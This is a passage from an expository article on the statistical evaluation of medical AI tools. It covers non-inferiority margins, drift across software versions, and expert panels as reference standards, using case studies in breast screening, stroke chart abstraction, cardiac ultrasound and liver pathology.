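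A program that flagged 4.8% of women at random would match the first readers' specificity and find 4.8% of the cancers. The readers' sensitivity is 38.9 percentage points higher. An AI that preserved 60% of this advantage would have a sensitivity of about 28% and would find roughly 560 of the 2,001 cancers, compared with about 870 for the first readers. It would meet the drug trial's standard for showing that a treatment works, yet miss more than a third of the cancers the readers caught. The margin for a diagnostic test therefore has to be justified almost entirely on clinical grounds.

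The constancy assumption also applies when researchers use a benchmark from an earlier study, as the SCARLET-1 team did with figures from the PI-CAI panel, and when a hospital relies on an AI's results from old scans. Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI in the background at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on scans from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, so nearly all the extra flags were false alarms. The AI's specificity was more than 5 percentage points below the readers', which exceeded the margin it had met on the older scans. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both services.

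### Margins in use, and the reasons for them

Five percentage points is a common margin in AI studies, but researchers differ on how strict it is. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) tested an undisclosed AI on UK breast screening data in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*. They wrote that the traditional margin of 10 points allowed too large a loss for breast screening. They chose 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, called even that "potentially still too large", and asked for a discussion of what loss is acceptable before any more such studies. Three years later, Kelly and colleagues used the same 5 points, which their trial management group had agreed in advance, and described it as stringent by the standards of older breast screening research.

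Researchers often choose a margin because earlier studies used it. *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis* (2026), a study of liver cancer on CT scans, took its 5-point margin from earlier deep learning studies. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 mammograms to simulate breast screening with an AI as one of the two readers. Its margin was relative, so the AI's result had to be more than 0.9 times the human result. It justified this margin by citing the earlier use of 10% for computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Reusing a margin makes studies easier to compare, but precedent justifies the margin only if someone originally had a clinical reason for it.

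Other studies give even weaker reasons, or none. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* explains its 10% margin by saying that a larger fall in sensitivity was unacceptable, which only restates the definition of a margin. Choi and colleagues gave no reason in their methods for the 5-point margins in their study of emergency ECGs.

Tani, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, based their margin on how doctors would use the AI. The AI was designed to detect oesophageal cancer during endoscopy, and it was compared with five experienced endoscopists at a cancer hospital. They reasoned that they could recommend the AI to general endoscopists, who rarely see this cancer, if its accuracy was no more than 10 percentage points below the specialists'. The AI was 5.1 points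 less accurate, with a 90% interval from −10.7 to +0.6, so it narrowly failed to show non-inferiority. The usual 95% interval would have extended to almost −12.

Margins on subjective scores are particularly hard to interpret. Bae, Son and colleagues (2025), in *CrownGen*, tested an AI that helps to design dental crowns. Two dentists scored 26 pairs of designs from 1 to 3 on four criteria, and the margin was 0.10 on the average score. The team cited precedents in the dental literature and called the margin conservative because it is 5% of the distance from 1 to 3. But an average can fall by 0.10 because one rating in ten drops by a point, or because one in twenty drops from the best score to the worst. A dentist might accept the first but not the second. In addition, about 95% of ratings in both groups were the top score, which left little room for a difference to appear. In CT research,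 *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* used a margin of 0.2 points for image quality, noted that others had used 0.5, and found no consensus on how to choose a margin.

The table shows what some of these margins would permit.

| Study | Measure | Margin | Largest loss it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushnan and colleagues | Sensitivity and specificity | 5 points | In their own example, specificity falls from 92% to 87%, so false alarms rise from 8% to 13% of healthy women |
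| Kelly and colleagues | Sensitivity and specificity | 5 points | Specificity falls from 95.2% to 90.2%, which doubles the false alarms |
| Choi and colleagues | Sensitivity and specificity | 5 points | Sensitivity falls from 68.3% to 63.3% |
| Tani and colleagues | Accuracy | 10 points | About 24 more wrong diagnoses among 237 suspicious areas |
| *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* | Ratio of AI to human result | 10% | A sensitivity of 80% (an illustrative figure) falls to 72% |
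| Bae and colleagues | Average score from 1 to 3 | 0.10 | One rating in ten drops by a point |

There appears to be no systematic review of margins in AI studies. Reviews of other non-inferiority trials suggest that poor justification is common. *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?*, a 2016 review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a 2024 review, found that about half gave a justification. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* could not determine how researchers chose 158 of 273 margins. Telemedicine may be a closer parallel to AI, because it also changes how care reaches the patient. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* covers 16 articles, of which five cited expert advice or clinical relevance,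 four gave a margin without a reason, four set no margin and one argued that 10% was typical of medical trials.

### What a margin means in patients

A margin in percentage points is easier to judge when it is converted into a number of people. If 600 of every 100,000 women screened have cancer, a 5-point loss of sensitivity means 30 more missed cancers. A 5-point loss of specificity means 4,970 more false alarms among the 99,400 women without cancer.

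The number of missed cancers a margin allows depends on which cancers the researchers count. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the 39-month follow-up raised the total to about 1,725 cancers per 100,000 women, so a 5-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about 86 more. Some of those would have been hard for anyone to see, and missing them might matter less to a screening programme than missing an obvious tumour.

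Absolute and relative margins can also permit very different losses. For example, among 600 cancers, an absolute margin of 5 percentage points permits 30 more missed cancers, whatever the comparator's sensitivity. A relative margin of 10% of the comparator's sensitivity permits more additional misses the higher that sensitivity is.

| Comparator's sensitivity | Cancers it misses, out of 600 | Extra misses with a 5-point margin | Extra misses with a 10% relative margin |
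|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 30 | 57 |
| 85% | 90 | 30 | 51 |
| 70% | 180 | 30 | 42 |
| 45% | 330 | 30 | 27 |

When the comparator finds 95% of cancers, the absolute margin lets the number of missed cancers double and the relative margin lets it almost triple. A relative margin therefore allows the largest drop in performance where human readers do best. If the comparator's specificity is 95%, a 10% relative margin permits a specificity of 85.5%, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 14.5%. A paper could use "a 10% margin" to mean either this or a 10% relative margin on the false-alarm rate itself, which would permit a rise only to 5.5%.

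In trials that count harmful events, a relative margin is often safer than an absolute one. The FDA notes that relative measures tend to be more stable when event rates differ between populations. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, examined 48 comparisons from heart trials with absolute margins. The trial researchers had based each margin on an expected event rate, but the actual rate was often lower. Greco and colleagues converted each margin into a ratio, applied it to the actual rate, and tested for non-inferiority again. The conclusion changed in 11 comparisons, and in ten of those the new treatment was no longer shown to be non-inferior.

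One of the ten was CLASP IID, a trial of devices for repairing a heart valve. The investigators expected 25% of the comparison group to have an event and set a margin of 15 percentage points, so they would accept a rate of up to 40% with the new device, or 1.6 times the expected rate. Only 4.8% of the comparison group had an event, so the same margin allowed a rate about four times as high with the new device. Keeping the ratio at 1.6 would have given a margin of 2.9 points, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority, because the upper confidence limit for the difference was 5.1 points.

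AI studies face a similar problem when a margin applies to overall accuracy, because accuracy depends on how common the disease is. In Tani and colleagues' study, 18.6% of the suspicious areas were cancer. The AI was better than the endoscopists at recognising cancers (68.2% against 61.4%) but worse at recognising harmless areas (83.4% against 91.2%), and its overall accuracy was 5.1 points lower. If half of the areas had been cancer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the gap would have been only about half a point. The share of cancers in the team's earlier studies was higher, between 38.5% and 56.5%.

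Counting patients still treats every missed cancer as equal. Kelly and colleagues simulated double reading with the AI as second reader and compared it with two human readers. The human pair found 40 cancers that the pair with the AI missed, 35 of them high-risk. The pair with the AI found 231 that the human pair missed, 215 of them high-risk. This result strongly favoured the AI, but a system could meet a margin on total cancers found while missing more dangerous cancers and finding more slow-growing ones. A margin for high-risk cancers alone would guard against this, but it would need a larger study.

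### Setting margins for sensitivity and specificity together

Many studies set one margin for sensitivity and another for specificity, and the AI must meet both. This does not increase the risk of passing a bad system, because a system that is too weak on either measure has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that measure. But a good system is less likely to pass. If each test has 90% power, the chance of passing both is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, since sensitivity is tested on patients with the disease and specificity on those without it.

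Choi and colleagues' AI met the margin for sensitivity but not for specificity. A higher threshold would have made the AI flag fewer ECGs, lowering its sensitivity but raising its specificity, and it might then have met both margins. But researchers have to choose the threshold before the test, as they do the margin, because otherwise they can search for a threshold that happens to pass.

Cushnan and colleagues tested two thresholds that they had requested in advance. One was meant to match the average specificity of second readers, because the radiologists advising the team thought the programme could not cope with more recalls. The vendor recommended the other, which gave significantly higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Whether an AI with an adjustable threshold is non-inferior therefore depends on the threshold as well as the software.

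Equal margins for sensitivity and specificity can allow different amounts of harm. If 600 in every 100,000 women screened have cancer, a system could lose almost 5 percentage points on both measures and still pass, given a large enough study. Per 100,000 women, it would miss nearly 30 more cancers and raise nearly 5,000 more false alarms. Choi and colleagues' AI failed despite finding many more heart attacks, because a gain on one measure cannot offset a loss on the other when each has its own margin.

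In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI's sensitivity was superior to the first readers' (54.1% against 43.7%) and its specificity was non-inferior (94.3% against 95.2%). The AI flagged about 208 more cancers and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. The loss of less than one point of specificity increased false alarms by almost a fifth, and Kelly and colleagues warn that such rises can be hard to see from specificity. Many programmes might accept this trade-off, but it needs its own assessment because meeting the 5-point margin does not show that it is acceptable.

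Researchers can also choose unequal margins that reflect the consequences of each error. *Multicenter Noninferiority Evaluation of Hain GenoType MTBDRplus Version 2 and Nipro NTM+MDRTB* did this for tests of drug-resistant tuberculosis. The margins for rifampicin resistance were 3 percentage points for sensitivity and 2 for specificity, and those for isoniazid resistance were 10 and 5. All four margins were 2 points wider in a second phase, which had a less complete reference standard. Widening them is open to question, since a weaker reference standard makes the results harder to trust but does not make a missed case of resistance less serious.

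### Downward drift across generations

A system that has passed a non-inferiority test may become the comparator in the next test. If each new system is slightly worse than the last, performance can decline a long way without any system failing its test, a problem drug researchers call biocreep.

In an invented example, radiologists find 85% of cancers. The first AI is tested against them and each later AI against its predecessor, and each is truly 3 percentage points worse than its comparator. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 1 point, each AI has about a 50% chance of passing. If four generations pass in turn, the fourth finds 73% of cancers, so it misses 162 out of 600, while the radiologists miss 90. If each generation were worse by the full 5 points, the fourth would find 65%. With a relative margin of 10%, which lets each AI find up to 10% fewer cancers than its comparator,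 the fourth could find as few as 56%.

An AI can be statistically worse than its comparator and still be non-inferior. According to the EMA's 2005 guideline, if that outcome seems unacceptable, the margin was wrong. A margin that looks reasonable for one replacement can also be too wide for a series of them, even if every test is valid, because each new AI can be slightly worse than the one it replaces.

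Software is especially prone to drift because developers update it often. Cushnan and colleagues point out that new versions complicate the use of randomised trials. Running the new and old versions on the same stored scans to show that little has changed is much cheaper, but small losses can add up over many updates if each version is compared only with the one before.

The simplest protection against drift across versions is to keep the original comparator, so that researchers test the fourth version against radiologists rather than against the third. Another is to use a fixed external benchmark, such as the failure rate that Sayers and colleagues use for hip and knee implants. Diagnostic studies have a further advantage over drug trials because, with a good reference standard, researchers can measure each version's sensitivity directly and compare the figures over time to detect drift.

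A fixed benchmark, however, again depends on the constancy assumption. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer mammography machine but 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. A benchmark set on the older machine might make a sound update look worse than it is, or hide a decline if the newer images were easier to read. Running the current version, the previous version and human readers on the same recent cases avoids this problem but costs more.

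### Wider margins where experts are scarce

The best case for a wide margin is in places where the AI would not replace an expert. Suppose a region has no radiologists, and 600 of the 100,000 women who could be screened have cancer. Expert readers would find 85% of the cancers and an AI would find 75%. The AI would fail a non-inferiority test against the experts with a 5-point margin, but rejecting it would mean that screening finds none of the cancers instead of 450. On this view, a strict margin protects patients from losing expert readers they never had. Tani and colleagues' 10-point margin rests on a milder version of the argument, in which the alternative to the AI is a general endoscopist.

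Some definitions of the margin take the new treatment's other benefits into account. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin as the loss that is acceptable given those benefits, such as lower cost or easier use. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* likewise suggests that investigators ask how large a shortfall they would accept given the new method's advantages. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage. The EMA's draft is stricter and does not let investigators widen the margin during planning on the basis of an assumed advantage.

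One good reason to apply the stricter rule to AI is that its savings may be smaller than they first appear. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, using the AI as second reader cut the number of human readings before arbitration by 46%. But the AI and the human disagreed more often than two humans did, so arbitration readings rose by 60%, and total reading time fell by 32%.

The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the loss. *Endoscopic optical diagnosis provides high diagnostic accuracy of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* accepts slightly lower accuracy from a diagnosis made during endoscopy because it is cheaper, faster and less invasive than a biopsy. The same patient runs the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis and avoids the biopsy. When an AI replaces a radiologist, the hospital may save money while the patient only takes on the risk. Shorter waiting times could also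 benefit patients, but researchers would have to measure this difference.

Where there is no expert, the choice of comparator is more of a problem than the margin. Researchers can test whether the AI is better than the care patients would otherwise receive. Tani and colleagues did not include general endoscopists, so passing the non-inferiority test would not have shown whether the AI was better or worse than the doctors meant to use it. A direct comparison with them would have shown this without a 10-point margin.

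The comparison also has to include harms. If the AI in the region without radiologists has a specificity of 90%, it will raise 9,940 false alarms while finding 450 cancers, and the region may lack the specialists to investigate either. Showing that the AI is better than no screening would not justify using it in a hospital where radiologists already read the scans, because there the 10-point shortfall in sensitivity would mean 60 more missed cancers for every 100,000 women.

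## Expert opinion as the reference standard

To evaluate an AI against a non-inferiority margin, researchers need to know the right answer for each case. In many studies, that answer is the opinion of a panel of experts. Researchers use a panel when a test would be too expensive or too harmful to run on everyone, or when no such test exists.

### Tasks without an independent truth

Whether a man has prostate cancer does not depend on radiologists' opinions, and a biopsy can usually determine it. When a study uses radiologists' opinions instead, as SCARLET-1 did for men without biopsies, a later diagnosis can still show that the radiologists were wrong.

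The timing of a seizure is different, because specialists have to judge it from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. A seizure can build up gradually from the background activity, and no other test shows in which second it began. Outlining an organ for radiotherapy is an intermediate case, because the organ has a real edge, but the scan may blur it and nobody can remove the organ to check. Facts in medical notes are similar, because a patient either received a drug or did not, but someone who has only the notes must interpret what the doctor wrote.

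Grading tissue depends on judgement too, because pathologists apply written definitions by eye. In MASH (formerly NASH), a severe fatty liver disease, they grade ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a test in which three liver pathologists examined the same 160 small areas of tissue and found ballooned cells in 44%, 58% and 69% of them. The pathologist with the highest figure counted a group of cells as ballooned that the other two did not. Looking more carefully would not resolve this, because the three disagreed about what counts as ballooning.

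If a definitive test exists but is expensive, researchers can run it on a sample of cases and measure how often the expert panel is wrong. When expert judgement is the only standard available, they can only measure how much experts agree or whether their grades predict something else, such as survival. For example, an AI may grade ballooning of liver cells more consistently than pathologists, but a study that scores it against pathologists' grades cannot show that it grades more accurately.

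### How much experts disagree

Grades have an order, so confusing grade 1 with grade 3 is worse than confusing it with grade 2. Studies of grading therefore often use weighted kappa. With linear weights, a gap of two grades counts twice as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed gap / average gap expected by chance)

In an invented example, two pathologists grade 100 biopsies from 0 to 2. They agree on 60, differ by one grade on 36 and by two grades on 4, so the average gap is 0.44. Each pathologist gives 25 biopsies a grade of 0, 50 a grade of 1 and 25 a grade of 2, so chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.75. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.44/0.75, or 0.41.

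The EMA lists the agreement that earlier studies found on the four features pathologists grade in MASH. The last column comes from a 2021 comparison of two expert panels that graded the same 100 biopsies. Each panel had three pathologists. A grade was final if two of them gave it, and if all three differed, they met to settle the grade.

| Feature | Weighted kappa, pairs of pathologists | Weighted kappa, panel against panel |
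|---|---|---|
| Fat (steatosis) | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Inflammation (lobular) | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 to 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Scarring (fibrosis) | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.71 |

On inflammation and ballooning, the two panels agreed with each other about as well as individual pathologists had in other studies, so using panels did not remove the disagreement. A research team that recruited a different panel would therefore have scored its AI against noticeably different reference labels.

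Kappa also depends on how varied the cases are. In one of the studies behind the table, pathologists gave the same grade for fat in 63% of biopsies and for inflammation in 60%, yet kappa was 0.61 for fat and 0.33 for inflammation. Kappa was probably lower for inflammation because nearly all biopsies in MASH trials have an inflammation grade of 1 or 2, so pathologists would often agree by chance.

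Heart measurements also vary between experts. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), a cardiologist's reading differed from an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same scan by more than 5 percentage points in about half of cases. Experts agree more when a document states the answer plainly. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026), two doctors and four medical students extracted facts from reports of stroke procedures. Their kappas were 0.90 to 1.00 for plainly documented items, such as a stroke severity score, but lower for the procedures doctors had carried out.

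### Turning several opinions into one label

Suppose three specialists each review 100 EEG recordings for seizures. All three see a seizure in 20 recordings, two do in 10, one does in 15, and none do in the remaining 55. The number of recordings counted as containing a seizure depends on how the researchers combine these opinions.

The cheapest option is a single expert, who would report about 32 seizures on average. The labels then include that expert's habits and mistakes, and nobody can tell how many other experts would have disagreed.

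If the researchers require unanimity, they keep 75 recordings, 20 of them with seizures, and discard the 25 on which the specialists disagreed. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the test is easier. Suppose an AI matches the majority opinion on 95% of the undisputed recordings and 55% of the disputed ones, while a human comparator matches it on 96% and 75%. Over all 100 recordings, the AI is almost 6 points behind. On the 75 undisputed recordings, it is only 1 point behind and could pass with a 5-point margin.

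A majority vote keeps all 100 recordings and counts 30 seizures, but it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous decision. A reader who agrees with the dissenting specialist is scored the same as one who misses an obvious seizure. With graded scales there may be no majority, and researchers then often use the median grade.

In a joint discussion, one specialist can point out something the others overlooked. But a senior or confident member can also sway the group, and any initial disagreement is lost unless the researchers keep the individual opinions from before the meeting.

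Adjudication means that two experts label each case and a third decides the cases on which they disagree. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, provided the third expert judges independently, and it takes less work. In the EEG example, the third specialist would review about 17 recordings instead of 100. The results can differ if the adjudicator sees the first two opinions and defers to one of them. Nobody rechecks the cases on which the first two experts agreed, so any mistake they share becomes part of the reference standard.

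### Keeping the panel independent

However the panel reaches its label, the human comparator should not be a member. Suppose three experts each label 80% of cases correctly, err independently, and set the reference standard by majority vote. Each expert will match the majority in 84% of cases, because their own vote helped to form it. An equally accurate AI or human outside the panel will match it in only 74%. The AI would therefore appear 10 percentage points worse than a comparator who sat on the panel, and would fail under most margins in use. The opposite bias can arise if panel members also labelled the AI's training data, because the AI may have learned their labelling habits.

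The panel should also reach its opinion without seeing the AI's output. Experts who see an answer first tend to move towards it, and the researchers then score the AI partly against itself. In the liver study, when pathologists graded the same biopsies unaided, pairwise weighted kappas ranged from −0.05 to 0.74, depending on the pair and the feature. When they reviewed grades that an AI had proposed, the range was 0.91 to 1.00, although the study's rules for overruling the AI account for much of this. If pathologists working this way had set the reference standard, the AI would have looked almost perfect. Showing the panel the comparator's answers would favour the humans in the same way.

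Experts should review cases on which the AI and the human agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements saves expensive expert time, and the cases of agreement cancel out of the difference in accuracy, as in any paired comparison. But this shortcut assumes that the AI and the human are right whenever they agree.

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 reports, the AI and the human agree on 900, including 40 on which both are wrong. A panel reviews only the other 100 and correctly sides with the AI on 60 and the human on 40. If the study counts every agreement as correct, it would report accuracies of 96% for the AI and 94% for the human, when the true figures are 92% and 90%. The 2-point difference is right, but both accuracies are 4 points too high.

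Sensitivity is affected more, because cases that both readers miss are left out of the total. In the invented study of 200 cancers that illustrated paired data, the human and the AI both missed the same 20. If nobody had looked for those 20, the human's sensitivity would have appeared to be 93% instead of 84%, and the AI's 90% instead of 81%.

A one-sided version of the shortcut biases the comparison itself towards the AI. Some studies start with the human's labels as the reference standard and ask experts to correct only the labels that differ from the AI's. Each correction in the AI's favour raises its score, but nobody checks the cases where the AI matched a wrong label. In the example of 1,000 reports, the AI's accuracy would rise from 90% to 96% after the review, and the review could not have lowered it.

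### The stroke chart study

Zhong and colleagues used this kind of review. Hospital staff without formal clinical training had recorded eight facts about each of 2,416 procedures to clear blocked arteries in stroke patients. The team used 22 language models to extract the same facts from the doctors' reports. The best performer, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the staff's labels 94.8% of the time. For each fact, the team then randomly selected 20 cases where this model and the staff disagreed, and asked the panel of two doctors and four students for the right answer.

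The panel sided with the model in all 20 disputes about whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug and in 19 of 20 about the severity score. It sided with the model and the staff ten times each on whether doctors had placed a stent inside the skull, and with the staff in 19 of 20 disputes about whether doctors had widened an artery there with a balloon. According to the abstract, the model outperformed the staff on seven of the eight facts, but it tied on one and lost on another, so the correct number is at most six.

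The staff's 0% accuracy on the clot-dissolving drug applies only to disputed cases. The model and the staff agreed in 95.5% of the cases compared, so even if the model were right in every dispute, the staff would be only 4.5 points less accurate overall. For the severity score, where the two agreed in 87.3% of cases, the same calculation gives a gap of about 11 points. Nobody adjudicated the cases on which they agreed, so neither side's true accuracy can be calculated from the study. With samples of only 20 disputes, chance can also affect the results substantially. The model was right in 14 of the 20 disputes about widening the carotid artery in the neck, but the 95% interval for that share runs from about 46% to 88%, so it may have no advantage there.

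The staff could also consult hospital tables with details that the reports omitted, whereas the panel and the model saw only the reports. If a table recorded a drug that the report left out, the staff's correct label could have counted as an error. This could explain some of the model's wins, and adding more cases would not have removed this bias.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model matched junior medical students, but those students had votes on the panel, which breaks the rule about panel membership. This probably had little effect, because each first-year student's vote had a weight of 0.1, while each doctor's had 0.7. The four students' votes added up to 0.8, so they could not outvote the two doctors when the doctors agreed. Because the doctors largely determined the answers, their reported accuracy of at least 95% is weak evidence of their skill.

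The model also affected which cases counted, because the team compared the other models only on items for which Llama 3.3 had given a valid answer. The team did this to exclude facts that the reports did not contain, but acknowledges that it may have biased the selection towards Llama 3.3's behaviour.

### The heart-ultrasound trial

He and colleagues avoided several of these problems by randomising and blinding. Their trial concerned the left ventricular ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, for example, whether to implant a defibrillator. Usually a sonographer, the specialist who performs the scan, makes a first estimate by tracing the chamber's outline, and a cardiologist then corrects it.

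The team took 3,769 scans from 2019 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and excluded 274 on which sonographers could not trace the chamber. It randomly assigned the other 3,495 to a first estimate by an AI (1,740 scans) or by one of 25 sonographers (1,755 scans). The AI was trained on 144,184 videos from a different hospital system. One of ten cardiologists then viewed each full scan with its first tracing and adjusted the tracing as needed. To help hide the source, the team had the AI trace only one heartbeat, although it could have traced them all. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest, which is close to what successful blinding would produce.

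The primary outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the first ejection fraction estimate by more than 5 percentage points. This happened in 16.8% of scans in the AI group and 27.2% in the sonographer group. The difference was −10.4 percentage points (confidence interval −13.2 to −7.7), so the AI was superior as well as non-inferior. The AI also saved the sonographer about two minutes per scan, and cardiologists spent a median of 54 seconds reviewing its estimates, compared with 64 seconds for the sonographers'.

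The margin was also 5 percentage points, but it applied to the share of scans changed. He and colleagues justified it as smaller than the natural variation between repeated human readings of ejection fraction. That variation is a reason not to worry about small changes in one patient's result, but it doesn't help determine how many extra patients may have their result changed. The team had expected cardiologists to change 8% of the sonographers' estimates, so the margin would have allowed them to change 13% of the AI's. The result was so favourable that this problem did not affect the conclusion.

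A more serious concern is that the cardiologist's final reading serves as the reference standard, although the cardiologist had already seen the estimate under test. People who see a first estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the first estimate is 60% and the cardiologist would have said 52% without seeing it. If the cardiologist instead settles on 56%, an 8-point disagreement is recorded as a 4-point change, which does not count as substantial.

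The trial data suggest strong anchoring. The final reading differed from the first estimate by an average of 2.79 points in the AI group and 3.77 in the sonographer group. It differed from an earlier cardiologist's routine-care reading of the same scan by 6.29 and 7.23 points. He et al. attribute this contrast to anchoring, but part of it may arise because the cardiologist in the trial was adjusting an existing tracing, whereas the earlier cardiologist may have measured a different heartbeat.

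The trial's 5-point threshold for a substantial change is smaller than the average gap between two cardiologists. When a cardiologist changed an estimate by 6 points, the original estimate was not necessarily wrong, because another cardiologist might have changed it back.

Anchoring is a particular problem for non-inferiority claims because it weakens a study's assay sensitivity, its ability to detect a real difference between two methods. If cardiologists had accepted every first estimate unchanged, both groups would have scored 0% and even an inaccurate AI would have been found non-inferior. The trial did find a clear difference, but a lower rate of changes could mean either that the AI's estimates were more accurate or that its tracings were more persuasive. Blinded cardiologists can't defer to an estimate because they know a computer made it, but they may still defer to a tracing because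 it looks neat.

The earlier readings help separate the two explanations because the cardiologists who made them had not seen the AI's estimate. A persuasive but inaccurate AI would have pulled the final readings away from the earlier ones, but the final readings were 0.94 points closer to them in the AI group than in the sonographer group (interval 0.54 to 1.34). This result is better evidence for the AI than the primary outcome, though the effect is much smaller. It still shows agreement between cardiologists rather than accuracy. A comparison with cardiac MRI, which measures ejection fraction in another way, would have come closer to an independent check on accuracy.

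In a post hoc analysis, the cardiologist's correction moved the result across 35%, the cut-off for considering a defibrillator, in 1.3% of scans in the AI group and 3.1% in the sonographer group.

### How regulators accept a panel's opinion

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that helps radiologists detect disease on images, makes non-binding recommendations. Decisions about particular products show more concretely what regulators accept. European and American regulators have both accepted one AI tool that was assessed against a panel of pathologists as the reference standard.

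The tool is AIM-NASH, since renamed AIM-MASH to match the disease's new name (PathAI, 2025). Trials of MASH drugs use biopsy grades to decide which patients may enter and whether the drug has worked. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024) describes manual grading as both the current gold standard and highly variable between readers. Most of the 23 liver specialists who answered *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* also considered it imperfect.

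In the main validation study, PathAI collected about 1,500 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists graded each one, and a third settled disagreements without knowing what they were about. Eight pathologists graded the biopsies without the AI, at least three per biopsy, and six graded them with its help. The test compared each group's agreement with the expert panel, using a non-inferiority margin of 0.1 on weighted kappa.

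| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

Pathologists using the AI were non-inferior on all four features and superior on inflammation and ballooning. The panel worked without the AI and graded every biopsy, not just the disputed ones. However, the panel, the comparators and the pathologists whose grades were used to train the AI all came from PathAI's network, so they may have shared grading habits that helped the AI.

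PathAI gave two statistical reasons for the margin. A kappa difference of 0.1 is half the width of the bands that researchers label "moderate" or "strong" agreement, and it is similar to the spread between different pairs of pathologists. The second reason is awkward because greater disagreement among experts would justify a wider margin. In the invented example of 100 biopsies above, a drop of 0.1 would mean seven or eight more one-grade disagreements. On inflammation, where the pathologists' own kappa was only 0.297, the margin would have allowed agreement beyond chance to fall by a third.

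The EMA also questioned the choice of comparator, because in a drug trial one pathologist with the AI would replace a whole panel, so beating individual pathologists is not enough. PathAI responded with an extra analysis that combined the individual pathologists' grades into a second panel. Pathologists with the AI agreed with the reference panel slightly less than this second panel did, but the difference was within the margin. In a secondary comparison, which separated patients with little or no scarring from the rest, pathologists with the AI did not meet the margin. The difference was −0.042, and the lower end of its interval was −0.129.

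The pathologists may also have contributed little when they used the AI. They could overrule a grade only if they disagreed with it by at least two grades, which happened in fewer than 2% of cases for any feature. When they disagreed by one grade, as they did in 15% to 22% of cases, the AI's grade stood. The AI alone agreed with the panel almost as well as the pathologists using it did, with kappas of 0.675, 0.416, 0.562 and 0.636. Pathologists who used the AI therefore had near-perfect agreement with each other mostly because they were keeping the same AI grades.

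That consistency is still useful in a drug trial, where random disagreement between pathologists can hide a drug's effect. But any bias in the AI's grading affects every patient. Kappa can't be used to detect such a bias because it ignores the direction of errors, so the EMA asked for separate agreement rates. Compared with pathologists working alone, the AI agreed with the panel 9.3 points more often on biopsies in the middle scarring stages, 2 and 3, but 8.6 points less often on those outside them. The tool would therefore place more patients in these stages, which many trials require for entry.

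The EMA endorsed the tool in February 2025 for use in clinical trials, as an aid to a single pathologist. The endorsement covers only the version PathAI tested. The FDA (2025) followed in December because pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Both regulators accepted a panel's opinion as the reference standard and individual experts' agreement with it as the level to reach.

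They also had some evidence from outside the validation study, because PathAI had used the AI to regrade biopsies from finished drug trials. In a trial of the drug resmetirom, the AI found that the disease had resolved without worse scarring in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo, while the trial's own pathologist found 25% and 6%. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the AI's grades showed a statistically significant effect. The AI may have been more sensitive, but confirming that would require other evidence that the drug works. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* also reports that the AI's scores predicted how long patients with advanced scarring lived without their disease progressing, a check that does not rely on pathologists' opinions.

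## Testing whether AI can stand in for one of the experts

Some researchers compare the AI with each expert separately instead of combining the experts' labels into one. They reason that if the AI agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, it could replace one of them. This method avoids having to decide which expert is right when they disagree, but it can't show whether the AI is right.

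### Replacing each expert in turn

The most common version measures how agreement changes when the AI takes an expert's place. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, a study of seizure detection in newborn babies, use these steps:

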